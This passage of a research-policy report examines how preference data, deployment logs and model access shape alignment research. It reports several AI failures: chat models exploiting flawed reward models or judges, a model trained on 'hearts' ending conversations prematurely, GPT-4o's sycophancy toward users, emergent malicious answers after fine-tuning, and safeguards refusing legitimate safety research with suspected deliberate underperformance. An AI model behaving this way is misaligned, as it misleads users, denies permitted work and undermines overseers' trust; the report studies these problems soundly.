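In the first appeal ruling, in September 2026, the Third Circuit instead held that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on summaries written by editors at Westlaw, its competitor. The court counted harm to a developing market for training licences against ROSS. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) describes this as hard to reconcile with the two California decisions, which both treated lost training fees as irrelevant. However, ROSS's tool did not generate text, and Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) stresses that the court left open how the law applies to generative AI.

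A university doing noncommercial research would have a stronger fair-use argument about the purpose of its copying than any of these defendants, but none of the rulings addresses that situation. Companies can also bear the legal uncertainty more easily. They can buy and scan books in bulk, and Anthropic was able to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit. A university's legal office is more likely to tell researchers to use openly licensed text or keep the corpus private.

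University ethics boards affect the collection of human judgments more than the use of training text. American boards generally don't consider public web text theirs to review, but they review studies that record who the raters are and what they believe. A company that hires raters to improve a product usually doesn't need this approval. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that review structures designed around human subjects struggle to keep pace with AI. Review takes time, but it also requires researchers to get proper consent, which makes the judgments easier to publish.

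### How a preference becomes a reward

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the earlier request for help with Thursday's talk. Answer *a* asks, "Have you written it yet?" and answer *b* is the twelve paragraphs of advice. A standard formula turns the reward model's scores for the two answers, *r(a)* and *r(b)*, into the probability that a rater will prefer *a*:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

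The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so equal scores give 0.5, and adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged.

The reward model might start by scoring *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 1.5. The difference is −1, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers *a* is 0.27. If the rater chooses *a*, the training program measures the error as −ln(0.27), or 1.31, then raises *r(a)* and lowers *r(b)* in proportion to 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. If it moves each score by exactly 0.73, the new scores are 1.23 and 0.77, and the predicted probability rises to 0.61. Real training takes much smaller steps and adjusts the parameters that produce the scores, so the scores of similar answers change as well. As a result, a reward model can score answers that no person has rated, but it also picks up accidental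 patterns. For example, if raters' favourites tend to be long, it may learn to reward length.

The formula also has a problem when raters disagree for good reasons. If seven raters in ten prefer the twelve paragraphs, the scores fit best when *b* scores higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The other three may have imagined a speaker who had already finished writing. The reward model gives each answer a single score for all speakers, so a chat model trained on those scores will tend to send everybody the twelve paragraphs. With more raters, a company could estimate the 70% more precisely, but it still wouldn't know which kind of speaker was asking.

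### What companies buy

Companies first bought human judgments from contractors without specialist expertise. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the method of training on such judgments, and Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. As models improved, ordinary raters could no longer tell whether a legal or medical answer was right, so companies began to hire lawyers, doctors and programmers through specialist recruiting firms.

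More recently, companies have also bought training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a travel-booking site, with tasks for the model and a program that checks whether it completed them. The model can then practise without a person judging each attempt. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Environments work well for tasks with a checkable result, but less well for judging whether a model's question was worth interrupting the user, unless the designer can simulate a user convincingly.

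Universities rarely buy judgments on this scale because they cost too much. At five minutes per comparison and $20 an hour, 100,000 comparisons cost roughly $170,000, while the preference-training run that uses them costs about $10 in chip rental. If the task needs specialists who take 20 minutes per comparison and charge $80 an hour, the comparisons cost about $2.7 million.

### OpenAssistant and later public sets

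In 2023 a volunteer project tried to give everyone the kind of data that companies were paying for. More than 13,500 people contributed through a website that split each conversation into small tasks (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). Different volunteers could write a request, reply as the assistant, write the user's next message, or rank the replies. The project merged conflicting rankings with a voting method. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 10,968 complete conversation trees, in which each message can have several alternative replies.

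The volunteers were far from typical of the public. In the project's survey, 89.1% were men and the median age was 26. A few very active people contributed a large share of the data. The rankings were also less useful than the team had hoped. Training on the set's demonstrations improved models, but reinforcement learning with reward models trained on its rankings did not add the consistent gains that OpenAI had reported. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this was partly because their volunteers ranked answers written by people, while OpenAI's contractors had ranked answers from the model they were training. If they are right, public preference data becomes less useful as new models appear, because its answers come from people or older models and don't contain the new models' mistakes.

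The dataset has another limitation for research on conversational grounding. The project assigned each turn as a separate task, so different people often wrote the user's request and follow-up. A follow-up such as "No, the talk is finished" could be a second volunteer's plausible invention. Even the person who wrote the request may not have had the need it described, so researchers can't tell from the data whether the assistant met that need.

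Later public sets have relied less on volunteers. For UltraFeedback, from 2023, GPT-4 scored about 250,000 answers. Nvidia paid annotators for its HelpSteer collections and published them under a permissive licence. HelpSteer3, from 2025, has about 40,000 comparisons. PRISM, an academic project from 2024, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked to several models and rated the answers to their own messages. This design suits grounding research better because the raters know what their requests meant. These human-rated sets are all still much smaller than the one Meta collected for a single model in 2023.

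### Judgments from another model

The main substitute for a human rater is a strong language model. The researcher gives it a request, two answers and written criteria, and asks which answer is better. The model's choice goes into the same formula as a human's choice would. In an early example, Anthropic's Constitutional AI from 2022, a model judged answers against a list of principles that people had written. Stanford HAI finds growing evidence that various kinds of model-generated data work in post-training, but no definitive evidence that such data can replace real text in pre-training.

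If each judgment uses about 1,700 tokens and the commercial price is $10 per million tokens, 100,000 judgments cost $1,700, about a hundredth of what the general contractors above would charge.

Model judges also have known biases. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But it changed its verdict in roughly a third of cases when they swapped the order of the answers. They also found that judges could favour longer answers and possibly answers in their own style. Newer judges are probably more consistent, and researchers can reduce the order effect by running the judge twice, once with the answers in each order. But high agreement with people doesn't rule out a bias that people and the judge share. A judge trained on preferences for full answers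 is likely to mark down a clarifying question, and it has no more information than a hired rater about what the user meant.

Providers' terms of use also restrict what researchers can do with a commercial model's judgments. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar clauses. A small research model probably does not compete with ChatGPT, but a university may hesitate to publish judgments that others could use commercially. The companies can use their own best models as judges without permission. Researchers can avoid the problem by using an open-weight judge, although it may be weaker than the best commercial ones. The licence for Alibaba's Qwen3 has no such restriction, and since version 3.1 Meta has allowed training on Llama's output if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

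A third option is to use a few expert judgments to correct a cheap judge. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Ye and Benton trained each model against a weaker judge, collected new written critiques from the expert during training, and used them to update the judge. The updates matter because a model trained for long against a flawed judge learns to produce what the judge rates highly while the real quality of its work falls.

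Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgments, and treated the improvement as the full gain. For the stories, the weak judge alone achieved 8% of that gain. Adding guidance based on the expert's critiques to the judge's prompt raised this to as much as 35% with about 3,000 expert judgments, 50 times fewer than direct training needed. Fine-tuning the judge on the critiques achieved about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer judgments than direct training, and the full gain with three times fewer. For the experiment plans, fine-tuning achieved the full gain with ten times fewer judgments, while changing the prompt did no better than using the judge unchanged. When the judge was trained only on the expert's numerical scores for the stories, the model began to exploit the judge's mistakes within 200 steps.

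A university with access to a few specialists should probably ask them to explain their choices as well as make them. It is unclear whether explanations from people would reduce the number of judgments needed by as much, because the "expert" was always a model and the team ran each method only once or twice. Even a twentyfold reduction on the story task would leave about 7,500 judgments, which would take one person 2,500 hours at 20 minutes each.

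### What public judgments can answer

Public preference data works well for comparing methods. Researchers can test two algorithms on the same pairs, measure how much a reward model favours longer answers, or find out how many comparisons a method needs. Other groups can repeat the work because they have the same data. Datasets such as PRISM, which record who the raters are, can also show where people from different countries disagree about what makes a good answer.

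The same data is poorly suited to studying the mistakes of current frontier models, because it contains few of their answers, or to studying long tasks that only a specialist can judge. Researchers also can't use it to find out which paid judgments led a commercial model to give long answers, because the company keeps those judgments private.

A university could answer part of the question about clarifying questions. It could pay for 5,000 new comparisons for about $8,000, ask participants to bring their own tasks, and test whether training a small model on the new preferences makes it ask better questions. It would still not learn how much interruption ordinary users will tolerate, because participants paid by the hour have little reason to mind one more question.

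## Feedback from deployed products

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes mind needless questions, and the company that runs the chatbot can see how they react. One reaction is weak evidence, but a popular product collects millions. Outsiders can obtain some conversations, but they can't test a new version of the model on some of the product's users and compare the results.

### How use becomes training data

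*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process at Meta in unusual detail. Meta's product lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chat with invented characters. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team built 15 versions of the model behind it, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested the last eight on the public.

An operator starts by storing the conversations. Meta had far too many to train on, so the team removed those that failed its privacy and safety checks, then thinned out requests that closely resembled one another. To balance the sample, it took at least 10% from the first turn of a conversation and no more than 3% from any single character.

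The operator then looks for signs of what users thought. A thumbs-up is easy to interpret, but few people give one. A user who requests a new answer or rewords the question probably didn't get what they wanted. Ending the conversation is more ambiguous, because people also leave when they have what they came for. Nie and colleagues tried five signals: heart reactions, thumbs up, thumbs down, written comments, and whether the user replied within ten minutes. For most of these, they trained a small model to predict the signal from the conversation.

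These predictions were too noisy to guide training on their own, so Meta also used annotators. Some read stored conversations and others chatted with the characters, and both groups picked the more engaging of two replies. The team trained a reward model on these choices, using the same formula as in the example of Thursday's talk. The team then took recent user requests, generated several replies to each, and kept the highest-scoring reply if its score was good enough. They trained the chat model to imitate those replies and used reinforcement learning to raise its scores further.

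The last step is a controlled comparison, or A/B test. Meta typically gave the new version to a random 10% of users and the current version to another 10%, and compared the two groups after a week. Seven of the eight new versions did better on both of Meta's measures, "breadth" (how regularly people engaged at all) and "depth" (how much they engaged once they had started). The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

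Version 12 was the exception. Depth fell by 2.9% in the live test and breadth barely changed. Yet on users' requests, the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for the successful versions. The chat model had learned to produce replies that the reward model scored too highly, and it was also using far more emojis. On requests from Meta's internal testers, the reward model scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, so a team without live users would have had two conflicting scores and no way to tell which was right.

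Recent logs were also more useful than old ones. Training the same model on requests from the latest version's users, rather than from users of earlier versions, increased depth by 10.6%. Reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on judgments up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats from the next three months no better than chance. Public collections of conversations are often a year or more old, so they are probably a poor substitute for current logs in this kind of training.

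Meta's results are only indirect evidence about alignment because engagement is a commercial goal. A character that keeps a lonely person talking scores well on both measures, whether or not the conversation helps that person.

The same process can work on a small scale if people read the complaints. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes an assistant for Nvidia's staff with 800 weekly users, who left 1,224 ratings, 495 of them negative. Among the negative ones, the team found 26 questions that the system had sent to the wrong component. One, about how many vacation days Nvidia's Canadian staff get, went to the component for holidays, but the answer was in the one for policies. A university that ran an assistant for its own students could find and fix errors like these, but it would have much more trouble measuring a small improvement.

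### How many conversations a comparison needs

A rule of thumb gives the number of rated conversations that each group in an A/B test needs:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the average share of negative ratings across the two groups and δ is the difference to detect. Chance alone gives the observed difference between two groups of size n a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, δ must be about 2.8 times that standard deviation. Solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or 15.7, which rounds to the rule's 16.

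As an illustration, suppose a new version reduces negative ratings from 2.0% to 1.9% of rated conversations. Then p is 0.0195 and δ is 0.001:

n ≈ 16 × 0.0195 × 0.9805 / 0.001² ≈ 306,000

The test therefore needs about 612,000 rated conversations in total. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025. If each had one conversation a week and rated 1% of them, each group of 10% of users would produce 500,000 ratings a week, and the test would take less than five days. Even an improvement in one conversation in a thousand would affect half a million conversations a week.

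If a university recruited 300 people who each had ten conversations and rated them all, it would have 1,500 conversations in each group. The study could reliably detect a fall from 2.0% to about 0.8%, but not a much smaller one. At ten minutes per conversation and the $20 an hour assumed earlier for raters, 612,000 conversations would cost about $2 million in participants' time.

The university does much better when the behaviour is common and the effect is large. If users have to correct the assistant in 30% of conversations and a new method reduces this to 25%, about 1,300 conversations per group are enough. A real study would need somewhat more, because ten conversations with the same person are less informative than ten with different people. A university can therefore test whether clarifying questions help people on tasks that often go wrong. It can't measure the small changes that companies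 make from one version to the next, or failures that affect one user in thousands.

### When ratings reward the wrong thing

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another Meta team (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model directly on users' reactions, using the hearts that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The team collected a million examples, including 100,000 replies with hearts, and trained a model to predict how likely a reply was to get one. The team then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3).

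In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the two versions trained for hearts received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the baseline. By the rule of thumb, detecting a 28% gain on a rate of 0.1% takes about 230,000 prompts per group, while detecting a 9.7% gain takes about 1.8 million. The smaller gain is also less certain than it looks because Han and colleagues assigned users to versions at random but calculated the margin of error as if every prompt came from a different person. The larger gain is big enough that this probably doesn't matter.

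Hearts increased, but the average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and by 16% with the higher one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher one, at which the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Some of the missing questions were probably empty courtesies such as "How can I help you further?", but questions that would have prevented a misunderstanding don't earn hearts either.

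Nie and colleagues found a similar bias in thumbs-up ratings. Users often skip the rating when the assistant asks for clarification and give one later, when they get a concrete answer. In the example of Thursday's talk, "Have you written it yet?" would get no rating and the finished ten-minute version would get the thumbs-up. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore scores long answers higher than questions. Meta's training method couldn't easily correct this, because it scored only one reply at a time, and the benefit of a question comes in later turns. An operator could instead reward a reply based on the rest of the conversation, for example if the user makes fewer corrections.

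A university couldn't easily do this kind of training because it would lack the users needed to supply the hearts and to show that the model had changed for the worse. The chips wouldn't be the obstacle, since Han and colleagues used 256 H100s for one or two days per run, which would cost about $15,000 to $31,000 at the rent assumed earlier.

OpenAI had the same problem on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

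The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the new reward weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Han and colleagues' controlled experiment shows the same trade-off, with helpfulness falling further as the weight on hearts rose. The evidence about GPT-4o is less clear because, according to passages that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, OpenAI had also changed the model's memory and added newer data. Its early assessment was that each change looked beneficial individually but that the combination may have made the model sycophantic.

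The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that neither OpenAI's usual evaluations nor its small user tests detected the sycophancy before launch. Some expert testers had concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were positive. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People may well like flattery when they rate it, which would make short-term feedback misleading.

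The Decoder reports that after the problem with GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI planned to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. OpenAI also said it would change its training methods and its instructions to the model to discourage sycophancy. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes the company's promise to make personal advice a bigger part of its safety work, because many more people were using ChatGPT for such advice than a year earlier.

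OpenAI's access to hundreds of millions of users did not prevent the new model's sycophancy, but a test that needs no live users might have. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had published questions for measuring sycophancy, which any university could have used to test the model. But only OpenAI could find out which training change had caused the problem.

### Conversations that outsiders can study

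Outside researchers rely mainly on three public collections of chat histories. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them and compares it with the other two. Researchers can also pay people for their chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses histories that a data company bought from volunteers in the United States.

| Collection | Size | How the researchers got it | Likely bias |
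|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3.2 million conversations from 1.8 million users | They offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for consent to recording | Users wanted free access and knew that researchers might read their messages |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations from 210,000 users | They recorded visitors to a website that offered 25 models | Many visitors came to try out or compare models |
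| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations on five commercial services | They found public links to shared chats through the Internet Archive | People share conversations that they find useful, funny or presentable |
| Paid histories | 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 users | A company paid users for their ChatGPT and Gemini histories from July to October 2025 | Participants were willing to sell their histories, and all were in the US |

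These biases are large enough to change results. Yan and colleagues report that an automated filter flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat as toxic, but 2.9% in ShareChat. ShareChat conversations average 4.6 turns, compared with 1.6 in WildChat and 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. About 72% of ShareChat conversations come from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude, so the collection can't support firm comparisons between services.

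*Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 128,569 conversations about coding and writing from LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and ShareChat. It measured how often people do some of their own thinking, such as testing or extending an idea, when they could simply take the answer. They did so in 4.9% of user turns overall, but in coding conversations the share was 5.4% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 9.2% in WildChat and 15.2% in ShareChat. A researcher with only one of these collections could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost three about how often coders do this, and none of the three figures may be right for ordinary ChatGPT users.

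Even a perfectly representative collection of conversations would not establish causes. Chen and colleagues found that conversations in which the assistant gave feedback contained more of this thinking, while those in which it asked questions often contained less than other conversations with similar support. Perhaps the questions discouraged people, or perhaps the assistant asked them mostly when a request was vague and the user wasn't very interested. An operator could settle this by making the assistant ask more questions of randomly chosen users. Researchers working from stored conversations can only adjust for the differences they can see.

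Paid conversation histories come closest to ordinary use, because people had these conversations before anyone asked to study them. Wang and colleagues examined 84,000 conversations about money and health, and counted how often users repeated a request or asked what an answer meant. In short answers, a more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests, but this association weakened as answers got longer. Their method doesn't need the company's cooperation, and a university could use it to study a specific group, such as students or patients. But the collection is private, so other researchers can't check the results, and it doesn't include the ratings or A/B tests that the companies hold.

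People can also donate their conversations. The ShareLM browser plug-in, for example, lets users contribute their chats to a public collection. Donors are probably even less typical of ordinary users than people who accept payment, since they need to be interested in the research.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that academics set up to compare models. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site ranks the models by their votes. Companies and universities do not get equal access to the site's user data, because a company can keep the requests that its models answer through its own servers. Developers with more models on the site therefore get more data.

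*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data from the Arena. This was 68 times the combined share of leading academic and nonprofit laboratories such as the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley, whose share would therefore have been less than 1%. Part of the difference came from private testing. Under an undisclosed policy, the organisers let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model and withdraw the scores they didn't want. The site also showed some models to visitors more often than others and retired some without announcing it.

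The team trained models on the same amount of text with different proportions of Arena data. It estimated a relative gain of 112% on ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests taken from the site, but little gain on other tasks. The data were therefore very useful for doing well with Arena visitors, but the experiment gives little reason to think that they improve models in general.

When the paper appeared, the organisers said that some of its figures and simulations were wrong, that every developer was welcome to submit models, and that it wasn't unfair to the others if one developer chose to test more. Researchers at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, led the paper, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. The organisers' argument is mostly about whether the rules were fair, but even under the same rules, a company that can afford to build and serve many test versions will collect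 more data than a university with one model.

### What companies publish about use

Companies also publish summaries of how people use their products. In September 2025, OpenAI staff and the Harvard economist David Deming released *How People Use ChatGPT*, which covered a sample of about 1.1 million conversations. They found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. A model sorted the messages into categories, so no person had to read them. Anthropic's 2024 system, Clio, uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar summaries. Analysts see only groups that include enough different users.

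Studies like these describe many more people than any public collection does, but outsiders have to trust the company's data. They can't check whether the model sorted private messages correctly, or how much the users the company left out, such as those who had opted out of letting it train on their chats, differed from the rest. OpenAI tested its categories against human judgments, but it used WildChat conversations because its staff were not reading users' private messages. The error rate could be different for ChatGPT if people write differently there. Companies also decide which results to release, and they are unlikely to favor a finding that their product often misunderstands people.

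The technical papers have similar gaps. Han and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes in the rate of heart reactions over ten versions of Meta's chatbot, but they removed the numbers from the graph. Nie and colleagues give exact formulas for breadth and depth without explaining what counts as engagement, so a reader can't tell whether depth means minutes, messages or something else. Readers still learn that one version did better than another, but nobody outside Meta can judge how much better it was for the people who used it.

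Some studies combine a company's logs with information from the users themselves. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach because logs record what a model wrote but not what effect it had. It cites a study of emotional well-being that paired an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the people who had them. One member of the paper's team works at OpenAI, as did many of the well-being study's researchers. Researchers who want to do similar work generally need a partner inside a company.

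### Privacy and supervised access

Companies have a good reason not to publish their logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and removing names doesn't make such messages anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters soon identified one of the users from her searches. A long conversation usually reveals more than a search. Yan and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from ShareChat, and a language model to look for any that remained. But someone who made a link to show a chat to a friend may not have expected researchers to collect it.

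Privacy is a stronger argument against publishing chatbot logs than against letting a few researchers use them under supervision. Statistical agencies in many countries let approved researchers analyse tax or health records in a secure facility, and check that the results don't identify anyone before releasing them. A chatbot company could do the same, or it could run code that researchers send in and return only totals. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. That right would cover a chatbot only if the European Commission designated the chatbot as one of these services.

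At Meta, outside contractors already read some users' conversations, since Nie and colleagues gave annotators full conversation histories after filtering them for privacy. A vetted academic under a similar contract seems unlikely to be a much greater risk. Companies can reply that every additional group with access makes a leak more likely, and that users may have agreed to product improvement but not to academic research. Asking users for separate consent would address the second objection but would bring back some of the selection bias that full logs avoid.

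How researchers are chosen matters as much as security. If the company picks the projects, it can turn down those that might embarrass it, which is already a weakness of internships and partnerships. An independent body that approved projects would reduce this problem, but someone would have to fund it and the engineers who prepare the data. Access to logs also wouldn't let researchers test causal claims, because that would require the company to run an experiment on its users for them, after an ethics board had approved it.

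### Which claims need such data

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that a claim about alignment should match the level of its evidence. They distinguish properties of the trained model, its responses to fixed inputs, its part in a longer interaction, and the behaviour of a whole system in use. They write this last kind of behaviour as

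B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is everything built around it (instructions, memory, tools and interface), and C is the setting, including who the users are. A test of M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. Their example is two hospital systems that use the same model. One passes on a question about a drug interaction and returns the first answer, while the other makes the model ask about medical history, current medication and allergies first. A test of the model would give both the same score.

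The team checked how far existing tests cover these differences. None of the 16 widely used benchmarks they examined scored whether the model helps users verify its answers, and only a few scored whether it asks for missing information or repairs a misunderstanding. Using real conversations didn't guarantee better coverage. For example, WildBench draws on more than a million real chatbot conversations but scores only single responses.

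The team then gave three models the same four sets of instructions in an experiment with 180 transcripts. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum on the team's scale, but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. This supports the claim that S matters and that its effect depends on the model. However, each combination of model and instructions had only 15 transcripts, and none came from a product in use, so the experiment provides evidence about interactions but not about deployment.

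Vishwarupe and colleagues also consider the objection that companies already measure their products directly. They reply that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a product meets the company's goals, which may differ from the user's. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports this reply, because its live tests were positive for a model that it withdrew within days.

Researchers can study some effects of clarifying questions without a product operator's data. They can compare open-weight models before and after preference training to see whether it makes a model less likely to ask, and they can test whether questions save people time by studying a few hundred participants who bring their own tasks. But they need the operator's data to establish that users of a particular product correct it less often since an update, that the benefit lasts once the novelty wears off, or that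 it extends to people who would never volunteer for a study. The operator also has to record the right things, such as corrections and restarts, which Shaikh and colleagues counted in Microsoft's logs. These reflect what users want more closely than hearts or minutes spent in the app.

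## Access to the models themselves

When an assistant stops asking clarifying questions, its developer can compare it with the version from before the last training run, but an outside researcher can usually only send more requests to the current version. During 2026, companies put new restrictions on their strongest models while opening some internal systems to a few evaluators they had chosen.

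### Levels of access

| Access | What the researcher can do | An alignment experiment it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Type requests into the finished product | Describe a quarrel from each side in turn and see whether the assistant always agrees with the person asking |
| Programming interface (API) | Send thousands of requests automatically, with chosen instructions | Measure how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects |
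| Token probabilities | See how likely the model was to write other words | Check whether preference training makes the model overconfident |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Test whether training in one narrow fault affects unrelated behaviour |
| Internal activations | Read and change the numbers inside the network as it runs | Suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether it behaves differently |
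| Unedited reasoning text | Read everything the model writes before its answer | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning admits to using it |
| Training checkpoints | Run copies saved during training | Find the stage at which the model stops asking clarifying questions |
| Unreleased models | Test a model before the public gets it | Look for flattery before a launch |

A chat window shows how a whole product behaves, including the effects of hidden instructions and memory. An API lets the researcher write the instructions and change one thing at a time.

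Researchers can measure rare behaviour with far fewer requests if they can see token probabilities. Suppose a change to the instructions raises the chance that a reply begins with the word "Have" from 0.1% to 0.2%. A researcher who can only read replies needs about 24,000 for each set of instructions, by the rule of thumb for A/B tests. If the API returns the probability of that word, one request for each set is enough. But APIs that return probabilities usually give them only for the few most likely words, and a word with a 0.1% chance may not be among them.

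Two studies from 2025 show what deeper access to a model adds. Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and found that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They could show that this happened, but not what had changed inside GPT-4o. OpenAI researchers later examined the model's activations and traced much of the effect to a few internal components, one of which seemed to represent a toxic character. Outsiders could do similar work only on open-weight models.

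A group can have one level of access without having another. A group that tests an unreleased model may only be able to send it requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it and read its activations, but usually gets no checkpoints.

According to Stanford HAI, developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, the most common form of release. Releasing freely usable weights was the second most common. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and they made it open source for only four. Without the code, outsiders can measure what a model does after alignment training but can't repeat the training with one element changed.

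### The model access gap

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from July 2026, calls the difference between what a frontier developer's employees and outsiders can do with its models the "model access gap". The outsiders include safety nonprofits, auditors, forecasters and academic laboratories. The post lists five causes, starting with the one its author expects to be most severe: developers may never release their best models, release them late, add safeguards to them, charge too much or limit use, or keep tuning methods to themselves.

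**Non-release** looked like the greatest danger because of Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually capable at cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic had given the first one only to selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that in June the company released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public and offered Mythos 5 to the partners. US export controls then interrupted access to Mythos 5. The author gave perhaps a 10% chance that this would be the last generation on general sale. One commenter doubted even that, because the companies need better products to keep their revenue growing. Another replied that they could keep the largest model private and sell smaller ones trained from it.

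By late 2026 the worst case had not happened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and that Anthropic developed the Fable line to release such capabilities more broadly. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. In September it gave access to selected organisations, and it planned to open the model to paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. It made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators also refer to unreleased models, so developers still have some that nobody outside can use.

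**Delay** matters more the faster AI improves. The post uses a forecast of "uplift", the factor by which a model speeds up software research. In June 2028, the forecast uplift is 2.8 for insiders using the best internal model and about 2 for outsiders using one three months older, so insiders work 1.4 times as fast. In May 2029, the figures are 1,700 and 84, and the same delay means insiders work about 20 times as fast. These numbers are speculative, and the author expects them to overstate the gap because much outside work isn't software research. The delays of 2026 did far less damage. Axios reports that organisations spent about two months lobbying for the first Mythos model before Fable 5 came out.

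**Safeguards** seemed a minor cause to the author, who had not seen outside safety researchers complain that refusals blocked their work. Several commenters then reported this problem. One worked on control research, which studies how to keep an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm, and said cyber safeguards had recently been a huge problem, even on the older Claude Opus 4.8. A strategy researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit, said safeguards blocked them reasonably often in about five days of using Fable to review documents and think through arguments. A third commenter met refusals on anything involving pre-training, even of toy models, and gave up partly because they feared Fable might be deliberately giving worse answers without refusing.

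Others had no such trouble. One commenter had used about 2 million tokens on interpretability work with small models, some with unusual designs, without being blocked. The group compared examples but couldn't work out what triggered the filters. These few reports came from people who chose to comment, so they aren't a reliable measure of how often safeguards stop safety work. But they show that researchers can't predict when they will be blocked, which makes long experiments harder to plan.

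The commenters also disagreed about whether evaluators should publicly disclose the restrictions they work under. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had announced that OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for a pre-release test. A commenter said that Apollo Research, another evaluator, had no such access to Fable. Some thought it sensible to stay silent, because special access attracts hackers and leads other groups to pester the developer for the same access. Others objected that outsiders were making the companies' arguments for them. The second view seems stronger for a model already on sale, because readers of an evaluation need to know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

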